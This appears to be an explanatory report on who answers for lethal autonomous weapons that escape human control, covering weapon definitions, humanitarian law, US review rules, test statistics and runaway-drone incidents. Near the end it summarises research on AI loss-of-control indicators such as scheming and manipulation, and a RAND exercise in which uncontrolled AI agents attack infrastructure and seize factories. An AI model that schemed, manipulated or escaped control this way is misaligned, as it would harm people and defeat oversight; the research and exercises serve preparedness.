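# Accountability for lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be fully controlled

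## When a weapon is beyond human control, and what accountability means

Lethal autonomous weapons, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without anyone approving the individual strike. Navies have relied on simple versions since the 1970s to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones circle over an area until their sensors detect something that fits a target description, and the software in some of them may behave in ways its makers cannot foresee. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. States have argued for more than a decade about whether that law is enough. Most of the argument takes place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members agreed in November 2026 only to continue the work for another two years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

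The hardest cases are those in which such a weapon kills people nobody meant to kill, when nobody could have stopped it. An officer launched the weapon, officials approved it, and engineers wrote its software, so it is not obvious which of them owes the victims' families an explanation. Being accountable for an act means having to explain it and bear legal, financial, professional or political consequences for it.

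### Who picks the target

A widely used definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive under which American forces develop and field autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on whether the weapon picks its own targets, so the weapon need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence.

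Under the directive, a missile that homes in by itself on a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, if a soldier chose those tanks. If the soldier instead sends a missile to hunt for any tank of a certain model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, because the directive treats a model of tank as a class of things and not as a target that someone has selected.

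The CCW's 128 member states have since drawn much the same line. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced in September that they had agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons. In an unofficial United Nations transcript of a session held just before the adoption, the chair explained that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A human has chosen the target when the attacking personnel have themselves identified a particular formation, but the weapon stays within the definition if they have named only a category and the system determines which members of it to hit. So loading a list of target features beforehand does not by itself take a weapon outside the definition.

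People usually describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. The German research institute GIGA (2026) puts the American Switchblade in this class. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, a person only activates the weapon. GIGA's example is Israel's Harpy, which hunts enemy air defences. The Switchblade and the Harpy are both loitering munitions, flying bombs that can wait over an area before they strike.

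It can be hard to distinguish supervising a weapon from merely switching it on. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. It says the owner's ability to switch the gun off does not put a human on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself. The same entry uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, whereas the American directive classifies a supervised weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous. The directive's usage is safer because an off switch does not change how the weapon is classified. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) complains that people routinely conflate these labels.

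Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners tend to prefer "meaningful human control", but nobody has settled how much judgment either phrase requires. The Pentagon may be reducing people's direct role in the use of force. A Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. President Trump ordered an updated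 version of the directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

### How people lose control of a weapon

A weapon is out of control when the people responsible for it can no longer predict, direct or stop what it does. A gunner cannot steer a shell or call it back, but nobody says the shell is out of control, because the gunner knows roughly where and when it will land. An autonomous weapon with no supervisor can also remain under control as long as limits on its flight time and area of operation hold, since these limits take the supervisor's place.

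There are at least four ways to lose control, and they take away different things. (The examples are made up, apart from the Phalanx and Iron Dome.)

A weapon may behave in a way nobody predicted. GIGA distinguishes software that finishes learning before deployment from software that keeps learning during operations and may pick up false patterns without any operator recognising the change. For example, a munition that keeps learning might hit several military trucks parked under trees and begin to give the trees more weight than the trucks. If the next vehicle under a tree is an ambulance, the munition could strike it before the operator, who has a working link and full authority to intervene, sees any reason to do so.

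When a weapon's communications link is cut, the weapon still works but its operator can no longer control it. For example, an operator watching through a munition's camera might see a school bus pull up beside the target and press abort, only for a jammer to block the command. The munition then does whatever its engineers programmed it to do when it loses contact. Under the American directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Without a link, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

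Sometimes a supervisor is too slow to control a weapon even when the link works perfectly. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, may both allow for human control, but *Warfare* notes that a person's ability to monitor and react is poor compared with the machine's. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers two kilometres in under three seconds. In that time, a supervisor would have to notice a mistaken attack, understand it and cancel it. GIGA therefore warns that this sort of control may exist in principle but prove illusory.

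Finally, an enemy may seize control of the weapon. Someone who has stolen the codes for a munition's communications link, or who planted a doctored chip with its manufacturer years earlier, could turn it against the town it was meant to defend. The U.S. Department of Defense counts cyber-attack, supply-chain infiltration and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of weapon failure. A seized weapon is still under human control in a sense, but the enemy has that control instead of the people who built and launched it. Those people may still have to answer for the security weaknesses that let the enemy take it.

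### The rules any attack must meet

Three rules of humanitarian law come up often in arguments about these weapons. All three are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the most basic rule. Attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack indiscriminately, for instance with a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A target's status can change between launch and strike. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes international humanitarian law, describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the strike, so that a target description that was right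 at launch now fits a civilian object.

The rule of proportionality applies to attacks on military targets. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what they could reasonably expect beforehand, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach, and an attack can be unlawful even if it happens to hurt nobody.

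Precautions are the practical steps people must take to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet once they have launched a weapon they cannot recall.

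Article 36 of the same protocol also requires an earlier step, the weapons review, in which a state examines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon at all. Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, told the CCW experts that each state should conduct such reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

### Five kinds of accountability

A breach of these rules does not by itself determine who is accountable for it, or how. For example, an army using no autonomous weapons might fire a shell that hits a farmhouse and kills the family inside.

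A gunner, or whoever trained the gunner, is morally responsible for a wrong, and can be blamed for it, if they knew enough and were free enough to act otherwise. This judgment doesn't require a court. Criminal liability is narrower because a prosecutor has to prove a case against a particular person, including mens rea, the state of mind the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who failed to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates may also be liable.

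Under state responsibility, if the shelling broke international law and the gunners were the state's soldiers, the state must answer for the breach and repair it. In general, nobody has to find a guilty individual first. Under civil liability, surviving relatives might sue the army or the shell's manufacturer for compensation. If the courts hear the claim at all, the relatives would typically have to show carelessness or a defective product. Political accountability is looser than the other forms. A minister has to explain the strike to parliament and may lose office over it, and voters may punish the government.

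One form of accountability often applies without the others. The state may pay for a destroyed farmhouse while a court acquits the gunner, and a minister may resign over a strike that broke no law.

The responsibility gap is a claimed situation in which a machine causes wrongful harm but no person can fairly be held responsible. Proponents argue that the people involved did not intend the harm and could not have foreseen or prevented it, and that the machine cannot bear guilt.

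The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument about weapons, and its critics doubt that the gap exists. GIGA accepts the argument, on the ground that no single actor understands or controls enough of the system's decision-making to be legally culpable. *Warfare* contains a partial reply: a human operator still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool, although blaming that person for unpredictable behaviour can seem unfair. GIGA's conclusion also looks too broad, because it describes a general void in accountability when individual culpability is central to only some of the five kinds. A state may owe repair for a killing even if no single soldier or engineer was culpable.

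### The test case

The following strike is invented so that its main facts are fixed, since the facts of real incidents tend to be disputed.

A brigade commander launches 40 loitering munitions to operate for 30 minutes within a 10 km by 10 km area. Each munition selects its own targets, but operators can call it off as long as the communications link holds. The maker's trials recorded no wrongful attack in 300 engagements, but none of the trials included jamming. During the operation, jamming cuts the link, and at minute 42 one munition kills six civilians at a market outside the area.

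At launch these are supervised weapons, with people on the loop. The jamming puts them out of the loop, but that alone need not mean a complete loss of control, because the commander still has grounds to expect the munitions to stay inside the square and stop after half an hour. For the munition that reaches the market, the commander loses those grounds once it crosses the boundary or flies past minute 30. From then on nobody can predict, direct or stop it.

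The maker's record of 300 trial engagements without a wrongful attack is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate of wrongful attacks were one in a hundred, and each engagement were independent, the maker would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting that record. At that rate, 40 munitions making one attack each would produce at least one wrongful attack about a third of the time. These estimates apply only to the conditions of the trials. The record contains no evidence about how the weapon performs under jamming, which the Department of Defense names as an ordinary cause of failure.

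The facts do not establish why the munition was still flying at minute 42, what its sensors registered at the market, or whether the commander knew that the trials had not included jamming.

### Two approaches to a runaway weapon

One way to deal with such a weapon is to use law to govern people and institutions. Before the strike, rules specify what officials must test and what limits commanders must set. Afterwards, investigators establish what happened, and courts, states and parliaments impose consequences. In the test case, this means examining the maker's trials and the decision to launch, and determining what the six families can claim.

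The other is the adversary approach, which deals with the machine. Forces treat a weapon outside human control as hostile and detect, contain and destroy it, much as they would an enemy aircraft. The American directive partly reflects this approach, since it requires that the military be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that show unintended behaviour. But an operator normally needs a working link to a munition to deactivate it, and the adversary approach is for cases where there is no link. In the test case, it applies from minute 30 to minute 42, when the urgent questions are where the munition is, who needs a warning, and whether anyone within reach can bring it down.

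## Deciding who answers for a weapon before it is fielded

In the test case, nobody could do much about the munition after minute 30, but many people had already made decisions about it. Someone had run the trials, someone had approved the weapon, and the brigade commander had picked the area and the half hour. If a file holds each person's signed decision and a record of what they knew at the time, the six families have somebody to question. Without that file, an inquiry depends on what people remember, or say they remember, after a killing.

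American delegates to the CCW talks argue that accountability never passes to the machine. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), they place it on commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons. With so many people accountable, each can blame someone else. Recording decisions before a weapon is fielded helps mainly because it divides the responsibility, so that one person answers for the tests and another for the launch.

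### The steps and the records they leave

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because of the word "some", a good weapons review does more than pass or fail a weapon. A lawyer might find a munition lawful over open desert and unlawful over a town. If the record contains those conditions, a commander who has read it cannot plead ignorance later. But the article does not oblige a state to publish its findings, so victims may never see them. (The United States has not ratified the protocol. It reviews weapons under its own defence rules, although the Lieber Institute calls these Article 36 reviews too.)

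A lawyer can review an ordinary shell largely from its blast and accuracy, but the legality of an autonomous weapon also depends on how well its software distinguishes a tank from a tractor, which the lawyer can learn only from the testers. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes an Australian framework that places the Article 36 legal review in the same stage as software verification, reliability evaluation and certification of the weapon's limitations. Australian officials must also keep an auditable record of their decisions.

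Testing produces records of plans, conditions and results, and the conditions are easy to overlook. An approving official could make better use of 200 successes with a statement that no jamming was used than of 300 successes without one. The records must also identify the software, since an update can mean that earlier test results no longer apply. A Pentagon instruction on software in general, in effect since 8 September 2026, should help. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models, versions and significant datasets. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and the developers remain fully accountable for the code.

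A senior official who approves the weapon can rarely repeat the lawyers' or the engineers' work. The official therefore answers only for judging whether the evidence was good enough and deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A signed approval records both decisions, ideally with any reservations attached.

Then, for each mission, somebody sets how long the weapon may search, where, and for what type of target. These limits are in both the commander's order and the settings a technician loads into the weapon. If the order in the test case gave 30 minutes and the settings gave 60, somebody loaded the wrong number. If both gave 30, the munition ran past its time limit, and the maker and testers have more to explain. The army cannot tell which of these happened if it keeps only the order.

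Training records can protect operators as well as count against them, because it is hard to blame an operator whom nobody taught to recognise jamming. In the United States, the military departments must certify that operators have had training in what the weapon can do and how to use it lawfully.

Finally, somebody authorises the mission. American policy requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but it provides no form for them to sign. A stricter rule would require one named officer to sign for each launch, on a page that also lists the limits, the known gaps in testing and what the weapon will do if it loses its communications link.

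### What American officials must approve

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sends most new autonomous weapons through two senior reviews. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Three must approve it again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in place of the research chief. A working group that includes the department's lawyers and testers supports them. This is what they have to verify:

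| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within what commanders intend, or else ends them or seeks operator input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
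| Failure and interference | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity designs minimise the chance and consequences | These protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including adversary action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions, and engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
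| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is available and in use, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | The use of AI is consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

If a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from what the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

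Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Supervised weapons that fire only at equipment are also exempt when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, or when they defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt too. Acquisition staff must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption. The directive does not cover mines.

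In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver clause covers the senior approvals and the checks in the table. It does not mention the directive's separate rules on realistic testing and legal review, so on a plain reading a weapon with a waiver still needs both. The clause sets no end date and does not require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons. After a bad strike, the Deputy Secretary would be the obvious person to question, but there might be very little written record of the decision.

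If the army in the test case were American, its munition would need both reviews. Although people supervise it, the munition searches for targets rather than defending a base or a vehicle, so no exemption applies. Before fielding, three officials would have to verify that tests had assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do. The record includes no jamming trials, so they could hardly verify this honestly. If they approved the munition anyway, their names would be on file with the incomplete test record.

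The blank cell for time and area looks like a weakness in the final checklist. Elsewhere, the directive does require testing to provide confidence that a weapon stays within the period and area its commander intended. But the checklist should include these limits too, because the weapon overran both on the way to the market.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense in 2023 that he saw the revised directive as a green light for commanders and project managers, who now had a clear procedure to follow. That is compatible with accountability, because a clear procedure also makes it clearer who approved what. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the review files may serve an internal investigator well and still be useless to the families. Reporters asked the department for months how it was running the reviews, and it kept quiet, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09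 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the reviews into law, require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Its passage was uncertain when Liang wrote.

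The 2023 text is the last confirmed version, but it may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering a rewrite, and NDTV gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out on 3 September. The official list, the Department of War's *DoW Directives* (the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense), still showed the text of 25 January 2023, without changes, on 13 August, three weeks before the deadline. September's news coverage does not appear to mention a new text, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

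### How much 300 clean trials prove

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and the reduction of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it puts no number on either. The research chief is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive does not state them. An official reviewing the maker's record in the test case therefore has to judge how much weight to give it.

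Suppose the munition makes a wrongful attack in a fraction p of its engagements. If the engagements are independent, the chance of getting through 300 without one is (1 − p)^300. The higher the true rate, the luckier the maker would have had to be. Testers commonly work at 95% confidence, which here means finding the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%.

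(A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.) The record therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. The true rate could be zero or one in 110. The 95% means that testers who always calculate this way will set the ceiling too low at most about one time in twenty, not that this munition has a 95% chance of being safe.

The one-in-three risk of at least one wrongful attack in a launch of 40 assumes this 1% ceiling (1 − 0.99^40 is about 33%). The actual risk may be lower, because 1% is roughly the highest rate consistent with the trials, but an official who has only those trials cannot rule out a risk of one in three.

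To bring the risk for the whole launch below 1%, the rate per attack has to be no more than about one in 4,000, and showing that at the same confidence would take nearly 12,000 clean trials. No maker is likely to fire that many live munitions. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation, and someone would have to answer for the simulator as well.

These figures assume that each munition succeeds or fails independently of the others, both in the trials and in the battle. If the maker flew ten munitions a day for 30 days, and each day's light and weather made all ten succeed or all ten fail, the trials would yield only 30 independent results, and the ceiling would rise from 1% to about 9.5%.

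In the battle, the 40 munitions run the same software and face the same jammer, so they may well fail together. In the extreme case, either all of them make a wrongful attack or none does. The chance of any wrongful attack then falls from 33% to 1%, but that 1% is the chance of 40 wrongful attacks. Correlated failures leave the average at 0.4 wrongful attacks per launch, but they raise both the chance of having none and the chance of having a large number.

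The lack of jamming trials is a worse problem, because more trials without jamming would not fix it. The 1% ceiling does not apply to a launch under jamming, and the maker's record is compatible with any failure rate in those conditions. If that rate were 10%, for example, a launch of 40 would produce at least one wrongful attack more than 98% of the time.

The 300 engagements may not have tested the time limit either, because a munition that hits a tank at minute 8 never reaches the 30-minute limit. An approving official can act on these figures before the weapon is fielded, however a prosecutor might later judge a commander who knew them. The official can insist on trials with a jammer running and a separate count of how often the munition stops when it should.

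### Older law on weapons that escape control

States have written law for mines, which pose a similar problem. A mine hits whatever sets it off, without anyone choosing the victim, and its owner cannot control it once it drifts away or outlasts the battle.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss their target. If a state can no longer monitor its anchored mines, it must notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

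The principle fits the test case better than the one-hour limit does. The jamming began after launch, so by minute 42 the munition had been without a link for less than 42 minutes, and a one-hour rule would have let it arrive over the market still armed. An hour may be reasonable for an object that drifts with the current, but a loitering munition could cross a city in that time. The torpedo rule is a closer match because it has no grace period. Under that rule, a munition that reached the end of its run at minute 30 without finding a target would have to be harmless at that point. "Harmless" is also a better standard than "destroyed", since a munition that blows itself up above a crowd could still kill people below.

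The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 sets legal limits on failure rates. For anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days. For other scattered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only as far as feasible.

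A similar rule for loitering munitions would need a much shorter time limit. If 10% of shut-offs were allowed to fail and there were no back-up, a launch of 40 would leave an average of four munitions armed past their limit. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of leaving even one armed would be about 4%, if the failures are independent. To demonstrate that rate, a maker would need roughly 3,000 tests without a failure. Testing a shut-off mechanism that many times is far more feasible than testing live attacks, because engineers can run many of the tests on a bench with a jammer nearby.

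The protocol also makes each party responsible for all the mines it uses. For scattered mines, the party must record the estimated area, number and types, date and time of laying, and self-destruction periods. An army that kept such a record for every munitions launch would know by minute 31 which towns to warn.

Mine law addresses only part of the problem, though. A shut-off rate limits how long a weapon stays dangerous, but not what it hits in the meantime, so someone has to decide before launch which attacks are acceptable.

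### Signing for an attack in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders make this decision in an advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would do the same for a weapon that will be out of contact, or that acts too fast or too slowly for a person to follow.

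Before signing, the commander works through possible scenarios in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and people who know the operation. They slow down fast actions and speed up slow ones until a human can judge them. The resulting document describes the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and the safety procedures. It also separates the functions the manufacturer answers for from the behaviour the commander has authorised, and states what the weapon must record for a later review. Devitt argues that if a state considers an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, it should have to set out the justification where others can scrutinise it, but does not claim that such weapons are justified.

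One objection is that nobody can foresee the attack. A target description that is right at launch may be wrong by the time of the strike, as in the ICRC's example of the bus. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of research in which medical directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, and this is some of the best evidence for the objection. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and conversations held beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Battles are not much more predictable. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to the functions people are able to plan for, and that an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement or deviate from its authorised actions.

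The objection seems right about some instructions but wrong about others, such as an instruction to stop, which doesn't require much foresight. Nobody could have known that six particular people would be at the market at minute 42, but the commander only needed to foresee that the enemy might jam the link, as any competent officer would, and to decide that a munition without a link stops searching and makes itself safe.

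Permission to attack requires much more. It depends on a judgement about who is in the area and what a strike there would be worth, and that judgement soon becomes outdated. A commander with fresh reconnaissance might vouch for a few empty fields over the next ten minutes, but vouching for 100 square kilometres over half an hour is harder, even if every munition stays inside the boundary. Limits on time and area therefore help contain a weapon that doesn't behave as intended, and also keep the earlier human decision close enough to the facts to count as a decision about this attack.

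Devitt's claim that the system cannot deviate is harder to accept. The brigade commander had in effect already given an advance instruction, to operate for 30 minutes inside a square, and the munition operated outside those limits. A signed directive therefore constrains the weapon only as reliably as the tested shut-off that enforces it. Signing could also become routine. Devitt warns, in discussing medical and other decisions, against reducing a serious choice to box-ticking, and an officer who signs several directives a day will probably stop reading them.

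Even so, a signed directive would show whether the commander knew that the trials had not included jamming, which the test case leaves open. Devitt borrows from the medical rule of informed consent, under which a patient's directive is invalid if misleading or missing information led to the choice. Likewise, a commander who received only part of the relevant information is not fully responsible for what follows. If the directive states that jamming was not tested, the commander answers for launching anyway, but if the maker or the approving officials left this out, they answer for the omission and the commander is less to blame.

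## Treating a weapon that no longer obeys as an adversary

A signed directive may show what a commander knew, but it cannot stop a munition that is still flying past its limits. Under the adversary approach, forces notice that they have lost control, identify the weapon and its owner, warn the people in danger, disable or destroy the weapon, and keep the evidence. None of this depends on artificial intelligence. American pilots tried to shoot down a runaway drone in 1956, and their attempt did more damage than the drone did.

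### The drone over Los Angeles

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an unmanned, radio-controlled Hellcat, a converted wartime fighter, from Point Mugu on the California coast. It was meant to be a target for missile tests over the Pacific, but it stopped responding to its controllers and turned towards Los Angeles. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* thought the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft might have failed.

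The Navy called for help, and two Air Force Scorpion jets took off to shoot the drone down. The crews fired all 208 of their unguided rockets, and every one missed. The X-Hunters, two enthusiasts who found the wreck decades later, blamed the equipment. A design fault stopped the automatic firing system from working while the jets were turning, and the drone was turning almost constantly. The crews switched to firing by hand, but someone had removed the jets' gun sights a month earlier.

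Some of the rockets landed in Palmdale. A fragment flew through the front window of a house where a woman was at home with her six-year-old son, and another rocket exploded on the road in front of a teenager's car. Rockets also started brush fires, one of which threatened an explosives plant. It took 500 firefighters two days to control them. Bomb disposal teams picked up 13 duds. The rockets injured nobody. The drone ran out of fuel, cut through some power lines and broke up in the desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport.

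The order to shoot was defensible, even though nearly all the damage came from the attempt to stop the drone. An aircraft with no pilot was heading for a major city, and nobody could have known that it would come down in the desert. The choice of weapon is harder to defend, because the rockets were designed to overwhelm formations of Soviet bombers by their numbers, and the crews were firing them above towns.

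Shooting at a runaway weapon saves lives on average only if it prevents more expected deaths than stray fire and falling debris cause. Suppose a drone left alone has a 1 in 20 chance of killing six people, which is 0.3 expected deaths. If an interceptor has an even chance of stopping it, shooting prevents 0.15 expected deaths, so it is worthwhile only if the expected deaths from stray fire and debris are below 0.15. Over empty desert that number is close to zero, but over a town it could easily be higher than 0.15. In 1956, the Air Force's fire failed to stop the runaway, so it exposed people to stray fire without reducing the danger.

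### Five steps, and who can order them

States have published little about who decides what when an autonomous weapon runs away, but ordinary military command suggests a workable division.

Operators are usually the first who could notice that a weapon has stopped obeying, provided they have information about what it is doing. After jamming cuts the link, a munition that has shut itself down looks the same on an operator's screen as one that is still searching for targets, because neither is transmitting anything. An army therefore needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the link, such as a radar track. It also has to decide in advance which signs count as a loss of control.

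Intelligence agencies make lists of indicators to warn of attacks. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the method to general-purpose AI. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours are occurring. Most of its seven indicators, such as scheming and manipulation, do not apply to a flying bomb, but two do. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an objective that worked in training but causes harm in a new setting. The other is gradual drift in a system's behaviour over repeated deployments. A munition also has plainer warning signs, such as flying past its time limit or outside its area.

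Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in real use put a system at level 2, a consistent pattern across deployments puts it at level 3, and at level 5 the controls have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. This scale would help an army decide whether to keep using a type of munition. It is less helpful to a crew with a few minutes to act, who need a single threshold and permission to act on it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an advanced AI model should trigger an emergency response, and recommends that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. In an army, the operator on watch should be able to declare a loss of control without asking anyone, since the declaration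 does little harm and a superior can withdraw it.

Identifying the weapon requires both the unit that launched it, which has the launch records, and air-defence controllers, who can see what is in the sky. They can easily misidentify it. In May 2023, Ukraine's air force shot down a drone over central Kyiv after 15 to 20 minutes of explosions near the president's office. The Saudi Gazette's *Ukraine shoots down own drone over central Kyiv* (2023) reports that the president's chief of staff first called it an enemy drone, before the air force admitted that it was Ukraine's own. In a statement quoted in Ukrinform's *Air Force tells what drone Ukrainian forces shot down over Kyiv*, the air force said it had lost control of the drone, a Bayraktar TB2, during a scheduled flight and suspected a technical fault. The mistake mattered little in Kyiv because the gunners had reason to shoot either way,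 but it would have mattered a great deal if someone had launched a missile in reply.

Warnings go through civil authorities, who run the sirens and phone alerts, or through a military hotline if the weapon is heading for another country. An officer shouldn't need permission to pass on a warning. In July 1989, a Soviet pilot ejected from his fighter over Poland and the empty aircraft flew on to Belgium, where it ran out of fuel and fell on a house, killing a young man inside. American fighters had followed it but held their fire over populated areas. Belgium's foreign minister complained that the Soviets had given no warning.

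An air-defence commander normally decides whether to open fire, under rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. In peacetime, over a state's own territory, the decision may have to go higher. Shooting down an uncrewed weapon is morally simpler than shooting down a hijacked airliner. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because this would kill innocent people on board, but the judges had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft with nobody in it.

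The Americans handled a runaway aircraft much better in 2009 than in 1956. On 13 September, controllers in the United States lost contact with a Reaper, a large drone, over Afghanistan. It was armed and heading for Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). An F-15E pilot shot it down with a guided missile. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order came only after controllers had exhausted "all options" for regaining control. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* said that the drone hit a remote mountainside, that there were no reports of civilian injuries or property damage, and that a board would investigate.

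Preserving the evidence can conflict with the owner's interests. In October 2024, a Russian S-70, a stealthy drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, strayed over Ukrainian-held territory. *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, says Russia shot it down itself. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports more cautiously that a Russian fighter appeared to have destroyed it, probably to keep it out of enemy hands, and that neither government had commented officially. It cites analysts who thought Russia had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming.

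A state with secrets to protect has a reason to destroy as much of the weapon as possible, even when the wreckage could explain a killing. The launch order, the settings loaded into the weapon, the radar tracks and any record of jamming are safer evidence because they survive whatever happens to the weapon. Before anyone fires, a commander can order staff to save these records. Someone outside the unit that lost control should take charge of the wreckage.

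### RAND's rehearsals for a rogue AI

Each incident above involved one aircraft that its owner could eventually recognise. RAND researchers have studied a harder case, in which the culprit is at first unknown and turns out to be software that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published in October 2025, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from that spring.

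Each run lasted two hours, and 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to count as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, killing 26 simulated people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories for no known reason.

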